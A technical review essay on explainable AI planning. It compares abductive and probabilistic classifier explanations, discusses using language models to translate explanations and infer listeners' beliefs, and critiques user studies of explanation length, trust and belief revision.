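The article calls for explanations that conflict as little as possible with the listener's beliefs, but this term increases with conflict. In its worked example, the listener gives the new facts a probability of only 0.09. After she rejects a belief she was 90% sure of, their probability rises to 0.5. The first term of the gain is 1, the second is 2.47, and the explanation's power is 3.96. An explanation that established the same conclusion without contradicting any of her beliefs would have a second term of zero and a power of at most 1.25. The measure would therefore rank an explanation she finds very hard to believe far above one she could accept immediately.

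The algorithm finds explanations by taking the k most probable worlds in which the conclusion is true and searching only among formulas that hold in all of them. This guarantees the explanation a minimum probability and leaves fewer formulas to search. On 37 planning problems, increasing k from 1 to 200 raised the number solved within 500 seconds from 28 to 31 and reduced the average time on solved problems from 82 to 45 seconds.

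The experiments on model reconciliation removed part of the listener's knowledge base and altered another part. With 10% removed and 10% altered, the probabilistic algorithm solved 28 of the 37 planning problems, compared with 25 for the ordinary one. With both at 50%, it solved 24, compared with 22. On randomly generated formulas it did worse than the ordinary algorithm, solving 21 of 32 compared with 27 at the lowest level of disagreement, because finding the most probable worlds took too long. The weights in all these problems were random, and the experiments measured speed and length, so they don't show whether explanations with greater gain or power are more useful to people.

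### Classifiers: values that fix the prediction

A classifier assigns a label to an input, given as a list of feature values. Suppose the hospital robot uses a classifier that labels a corridor unsafe if at least three of its five sensors report damage. In one corridor, sensors 1, 2 and 3 report damage, and sensors 4 and 5 don't.

An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of feature values that fix it by themselves, with no value to spare. If κ is the classifier and v the input, the set of features S must satisfy

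κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that agrees with v on S,

and no smaller set inside S may do the same. In the example, S is {1, 2, 3}. Once these three sensors have reported damage, the other two can't change the label.

Hitting sets work here too. Changing the reading of sensor 1, 2 or 3 alone could reverse the prediction, so an explanation has to include all three.

A probabilistic explanation requires only that the values make the prediction likely enough:

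P(κ(x) = κ(v) | x agrees with v on S) ≥ δ.

Vasileiou and colleagues describe work by Izza and colleagues from 2023 that computes explanations of this kind for decision trees and other classifiers. In the sensor example, let δ be 0.8 and suppose that each unreported sensor is equally likely to report damage or not. Two sensors are then enough, but the explanation isn't monotonic:

| Readings the listener knows | Probability of "unsafe" |
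|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 87.5% |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 75% |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 50% |
| all five | 100% |

Every reading in the table is true, yet learning about sensor 4 pushes the probability below the threshold. An abductive explanation can't fail this way, because further readings only narrow a set of inputs that already have the same label.

The percentages also depend on the assumption that the sensors are independent. If sensors 2 and 3 always agreed, damage reports from sensors 1 and 2 would guarantee the label, and the abductive explanation would need only those two. Designers can therefore shorten explanations by excluding inputs that never occur. In CLIME, a related method, users state constraints on the inputs that the method varies to generate an explanation.

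### How hard classifier explanations are to find

The following bounds for polynomial-time classifiers come directly from the definitions. One input that agrees on a set of features but has a different label is enough to show that the set isn't sufficient. Checking sufficiency is therefore in coNP, like checking whether a plan is optimal. Asking whether some set of at most k features is sufficient puts "there is a set" in front of "for every input", so this question is in Σ₂ᵖ, which also contains the search for a shortest plan explanation. The question can be much easier for a particular classifier. In the example, the robot need only name three sensors that report damage.

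An abductive explanation doesn't have to be the shortest possible, which makes it easier to find. One can start with all the features and try to remove each in turn, keeping a feature only if the prediction would no longer be guaranteed without it. With n features, this takes n checks, because a feature that was necessary earlier stays necessary as the set shrinks.

For probabilistic explanations, one pass may leave in a sensor that is no longer needed. If the robot tries to remove sensors 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5 in that order, it keeps the first three and removes the last two, which leaves {1, 2, 3}. Sensor 3 was necessary while the readings from sensors 4 and 5 counted against the prediction, but once those are removed, {1, 2} is enough. Each check is also harder in general, since the robot has to add up the probabilities of many inputs instead of looking for one counterexample. Vasileiou and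 colleagues note that computing the probability of a logical formula is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class of counting problems.

An abductive explanation guarantees the prediction and is monotonic. A probabilistic explanation can be shorter because it guarantees neither the prediction nor monotonicity, but it isn't necessarily easier to compute.

### No mental model to correct

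These comparisons don't account for what the listener already believes. Suppose the commander can see all five readings but thinks the classifier needs four reports of damage. The abductive explanation lists three readings she already knows, so she still can't understand why the label is "unsafe". She needs to be told that three reports are enough, but no set of feature values contains this fact, because her mistake is about the classifier rather than the input.

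Vasileiou and colleagues call explanations that ignore the listener's beliefs monolithic. An abductive explanation is monolithic, much like the soliloquies of early planning systems. The listener need not have had either the input or the classifier in mind. An abductive explanation rules out different labels for inputs that share certain values, whereas a complete plan explanation rules out better plans.

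Model reconciliation could still apply to classifiers. If we wrote the classifier's rule as a logical formula, we could treat the commander's mistaken rule as a belief for her to give up. The robot would then tell her facts about the readings or the rule, depending on which she lacked. This is practical for a short rule about sensors. For a large neural network, an exact formula may be far too big to explain or even to search, and any guarantees from an approximate formula would apply only to the approximation.

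### Language models as translators, listeners and planners

Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that a logical system could select the content of an explanation and a language model could put it into ordinary English. Two of them have presented such a system for planning university courses.

If the translation is accurate, the explanation keeps whatever guarantees the logical system gave it, but even a small omission can mislead the operator. If the language model turned the Fetch explanation {b, c} into a fluent sentence that mentioned only the crouch, she would think the plan was impossible. The language model can also mistranslate her question. If she asks why the robot didn't use the cellar and the model passes on a question about the corridor, the robot will correctly answer a question she didn't ask.

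The second use is to work out what the listener believes. According to the 2026 article on assistive robotics, users would find it cumbersome to spell out their mental models. Conversation is an obvious alternative. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, Tang and others showed in 2025 that a system can use probabilistic logic to learn a model of a person from past dialogues. Such a model fits the weighted formulas above, because the system can give a low weight to a belief that the person only hinted at.

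When a robot uses a language model to infer its commander's mental model, completeness and monotonicity hold only for the inferred model. If the commander says "I thought you'd go through the cellar", she may believe that the door is unlocked, that the robot has a key or that it can force the lock. A system that assumes one of these could produce an explanation that is complete for the inferred model but useless to her. It would be safer to mark all three as uncertain and look for an explanation that works in every case. A planner would still check the explanation, but only against the possible beliefs that the language model had proposed.

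A robot can also rely less on the mental model by saying more. If it gives the listener a full set of facts that entail the conclusion, the argument holds whatever else she believes, provided she gives up anything that contradicts those facts. The explanation is less concise, but the robot doesn't have to guess what she already knows.

The guarantees are hardest to keep when the language model makes the decision itself. The definitions compare two explicit models, and a language model has no list of preconditions, effects and costs to compare with the listener's. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not apply where a decision process is difficult to express in logic. One could ask the language model for its reasons, turn them into formulas and use a solver to check whether they entail the decision. Even if they do, the language model might have reached the decision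 in some other way.

A designer can avoid this problem by letting the language model propose a plan and having a planner check it against an explicit model of the task. The robot can then explain why the plan is optimal in that model, even if nobody knows how the language model produced it. If the plan isn't optimal, the planner can replace it before the robot has to explain anything.

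## How people give and use short and full explanations

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues reported two experiments on whether people want short explanations and whether they draw the right conclusions from them. Sreedharan and colleagues described both more fully in the 2021 article. Participants explained a robot's route to a teammate in one study and judged a robot's route in the other. Both studies used the same 12 maps of a building after a disaster. Rubble blocked some passages, and the robot's map and the teammate's map differed on where it was.

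### Explaining a route to a teammate

The first study recruited 27 students by email and dropped five who had misunderstood the instructions. Each participant saw the correct map, with the robot's plan drawn on it, beside the teammate's faulty map. They marked corrections on the faulty map until they thought the corrections would convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve participants could mark as much as they liked, and the researchers asked the other ten to use as little information as they felt they needed.

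The researchers then compared each set of marks with what the algorithms would have produced: every difference between the maps (an MPE), the smallest set of differences that makes the plan optimal (an MCE), or a set tied to the plan itself (a PPE). Participants who were free to choose mostly marked every difference, and only those told to be brief mostly gave MCEs. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to.

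These results come from 144 explanations in the free group and 120 in the brief group, 12 per person. But someone who lists everything on one map will probably do so on the next, so the relevant sample sizes are closer to the number of people, 12 and 10. None of the published accounts reports a statistical test.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the free group listed everything because the lists were short and nobody was in a hurry. Another possible reason is that a full list is easier to produce. Marking every difference only requires comparing two maps, whereas finding an MCE requires working out which differences affect the choice of route. A planner avoids the same search when it lists all its model differences. A full list is also monotonic, so some participants may have given one to spare their teammate later surprises. The experiment can't separate these motives.

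The brief group's results show that people can find MCEs by hand on small maps, but not that they would choose to. The summary of results says this group's ability to communicate was "explicitly restricted". That overstates the case, because participants were told to be brief but had no limit on the number of marks they could make.

Two of Chakraborti and colleagues' other predictions came true, but the study's design made this likely. They predicted that people would explain plans by pointing out differences between the maps, and they acknowledge that they had primed participants to do so. They also predicted that people would prefer complete explanations to PPEs, but both groups were told to show that the plan was optimal, which is what completeness means.

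The explanations participants added unprompted are more informative. Participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many in the free group wrote further explanations on their worksheets. Some compared the plan with particular alternatives, and some added up the costs of different routes. A listener with a corrected map still has to work out which route is best, and these notes would have saved her some of that work.

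### Judging the robot's route

In the second study, 27 participants aged 19 to 31, of whom 22 were men and four were women, played the part of the commander. They knew that their map might differ from the robot's. For each map, they looked at the robot's plan and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could also ask for an explanation first, or pass. The scoring was as follows:

| Action | Points |
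|---|---|
| Judge the plan correctly | +50 |
| Mistake an optimal plan for a suboptimal one, or the reverse | −20 |
| Ask for an explanation | −5 |
| Pass | 0 |
| Accept a plan that can't be carried out | −400 |

The last penalty was meant to discourage guessing, and no plan in the study triggered it. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 for a high score.

On six maps the robot always presented its own optimal plan. On the other six, it sometimes presented a plan that was optimal on the participant's map or a compromise between the two. Participants who asked about an optimal plan received an MCE, a PPE or an MPE at random.

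The researchers plotted accuracy for each type of explanation and reported that people were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". After an MCE or an MPE, the correct choice was to call the plan optimal. On some maps, the modified PPE showed only that the plan worked. The accounts give the number of these maps as four in one place and five in another. On these maps, the researchers counted "workable" as correct, and they report that participants usually chose it. Someone who trusted the robot and called the plan optimal would have been right about the plan but scored as wrong.

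The maps with an incomplete PPE provide the best evidence that people understood what they had read. On the other maps, a participant who assumed that the robot was competent and always answered "optimal" would also have done well. The accuracy figures include only people who asked for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues excluded the others because those participants might have been imagining a different map from the one on the screen. This is reasonable, but it leaves no comparison with people who judged the same plans unaided, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

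The study doesn't establish whether MCEs or MPEs are better. It suggests that both work when the full list of corrections is short, which is when conciseness probably matters least. A commander with fifty corrections to read might do much worse with an MPE, but no participant had a list that long.

### Who asked for an explanation

According to the theory, a listener needs an explanation when the plan looks suboptimal in her model, but not when it looks optimal. But participants didn't ask for an explanation in about 40% of cases where the plan was suboptimal on their map, and they did ask for one in about a third of cases where it was optimal.

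The 40% is surprising given the incentives. If an explanation settles the matter, asking for one and answering correctly earns 45 points. Someone who answers unaided and is right with probability p can expect

50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20,

which exceeds 45 only if p is above about 93%. Asking on all 12 maps and judging every plan correctly gave a score of 540, exactly enough for the top bonus. A single wrong answer put that bonus out of reach. So participants who didn't ask must have felt very sure, or not thought much about the odds.

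Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the missing requests mostly to people's limited ability to reason about plans, and partly to the theory itself. A participant who overlooks the better route on her own map sees nothing to ask about. Trust in the robot could also have reduced requests, although the researchers found no sign that requests became rarer as the game went on.

Some participants asked for an explanation they didn't need, and the robot gave them an empty one. They knew that their map might be wrong, so a plan that looked optimal on it might not be. Their doubt was reasonable, because plans that suited the participant's map were, on average, far worse for the robot than its own optimal plans. The researchers attribute the unnecessary requests to caution encouraged by the scoring and to the effort of checking a plan by eye.

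People also differed in how often they asked for an explanation. In the 2018 report, the distribution has two peaks, which Chakraborti and colleagues interpret as a cautious group and a less cautious one. If so, few participants asked at close to the average rate, and a robot would do better to learn how often its own commander wants an explanation.

The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The 2018 report bases them on 382 plans that required an explanation, 25 compromise plans and 40 plans that suited the participant's map, a total of 447. But 27 people with 12 maps each could have judged only 324 plans. The reports don't explain the difference.

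### No test of monotonicity

Chakraborti and colleagues left minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs) out of both studies because MMEs matter most in long-term interactions, and the game treated each map separately. No participant accepted an explanation and then learned another true fact about the same map. The studies therefore don't show whether people notice when a later fact invalidates an explanation, whether they mind, or whether they would read an extra edit to prevent it.

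The results may not extend far beyond maps. The researchers chose maps because non-experts can read them easily, and a blocked passage is about the simplest mistake a planning model can contain. The Fetch robot's operator has to learn how actions depend on each other, which a picture of a building can't show. Most participants were also young men, and those in the first study all came from one university.

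### Choosing between equivalent explanations

Every difference on the maps concerned the initial state, so the two studies couldn't show whether people prefer some kinds of edits to others. Zahedi and colleagues found the preference for edits about the effects of actions in a separate 2019 study, which used plans for transporting cargo.

That preference could break ties between equally short explanations, but it shouldn't replace the count of edits. In the keycard example, the listener might prefer to hear that the robot picks up a keycard, because this edit concerns an effect. But that explanation would also need an edit about the lift, whereas the edit about the door is enough by itself.

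The finding is also about which explanation people like, not which one helps them judge plans correctly. So is the slight preference for added facts over deleted rules that Tang and colleagues used to set their costs.

### Later studies of length

In the first search-and-rescue study, people gave long explanations when left to themselves. A larger study of meeting schedules points toward shorter ones. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, consider a user who asks why a scheduler chose one timetable over another. The explanation adds up what each timetable costs the people attending. It has to include every relevant cost of the chosen timetable, but it can stop listing costs of the alternative once they add up to that total. If the chosen timetable costs 2 and the alternative costs one person 3, the explanation can omit that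 the alternative costs someone else 2.

Researchers recruited 130 people online and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each participant compared two explanations of the same schedule, one of which mentioned the preferences of more people than the other.

| Preferences mentioned | Found the shorter one easier to understand | Would give the shorter one to others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
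| 2 or 4 | 81.0% | 77.8% |

The last column seems to contradict the search-and-rescue result, since these participants were also choosing what to tell someone else. But they were shown both explanations and didn't have to work out what to omit. This fits the suggestion that the students marked every difference partly to save effort, although the two tasks differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Rachmut and colleagues asked only which explanation seemed easier and didn't check what people had understood.

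Unlike MCEs, the study's short explanations are also monotonic as long as costs can't be negative. Each omitted cost would only make the alternative look worse, so a user who learns about it later has no reason to change her mind. Participants who preferred the short explanations therefore gave up no monotonicity, and we can't infer from the study what they would choose if later information could undermine a short explanation.

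People sometimes prefer more detail. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated three designs for explaining how a robot avoids objects. They rated the design with richer, more actionable information as more complete than one of the others (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference in ratings for sufficient detail narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058), and differences in trust were weaker still. The completeness ratings come from a satisfaction questionnaire and may not match whether a listener can still think of a better plan after hearing the explanation.

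These results may be compatible. In the scheduling study, the shorter explanation already answered the question, so the rest was redundant, but a person deciding how to respond to a robot may be able to use the extra detail. Testing this would require varying length separately from content. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) describes such a design, which combines two levels of verbosity with two levels of justification, so a robot can give its reason briefly or go into detail without giving a reason.

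Research on language models gives reason not to rely on ratings at all. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

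The search-and-rescue game couldn't have revealed this problem, because the robot's explanations were always true. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the language-model results suggest that it might have grown just as much if the robot's map had been wrong. Caglar and colleagues' study of advertising routes raises a similar doubt, since a fuller explanation there increased trust in a designer whose interests differed from the participants'.

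### When a new fact contradicts an old belief

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on later contradictions. Participants read everyday statements and then a fact that contradicted them. For example, they read that people who are worried find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, then learned that she can concentrate. They could restore consistency by giving up either the general rule or the belief that she is worried.

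Most participants changed the rule. A typical reason was that people with good ways of coping can concentrate even when they are worried.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Larger revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | explain the contradiction | 416 of 499 (83%) |
| 2 | 60 | revise beliefs after reading an explanation | 413 of 483 (86%) |
| 3 | 60 | the same, with rules split into specific cases | 317 of 472 (67%) |

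*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) had already described two experiments like the first two and reached the same conclusion, that people revise their beliefs more than they need to.

The result of the first two experiments depends on what counts as a larger revision. Vasileiou and colleagues count any change to a rule as larger because a rule covers many cases, but they note that a standard theory treats giving up the rule and giving up the fact as equally small. The third experiment avoids this problem by counting changed statements. When one change was enough, participants made an average of 2.14 or 2.87, depending on the type of problem. When at most two were necessary, they made an average of 3.81. The extra changes needn't be a mistake, since someone who learns that coping strategies help one worried person has reason to doubt the same claim about others.

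The result is relevant to model reconciliation, although none of these participants was judging a plan. Every definition in model reconciliation assumes that the listener makes exactly the edits she hears. Suppose the robot tells the hospital commander that the north corridor has collapsed. She may conclude that her floor plan is out of date and stop relying on anything else it shows, including the locked cellar door. The one-edit explanation works only while she believes that door is locked, so it could fail as soon as she hears it, even if she learns nothing else about the building.

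An MME would protect her here because it also mentions the rubble in the cellar passage. It wouldn't help if her doubts led her to believe something false, for instance that the courtyard must be blocked too.

Researchers could test this directly by giving some participants an MCE and others an MME, asking whether the plan is the best one, then revealing another true fact and asking again. If people revise their maps as broadly as they revised everyday beliefs, some of those given the MCE would already doubt the plan when first asked.
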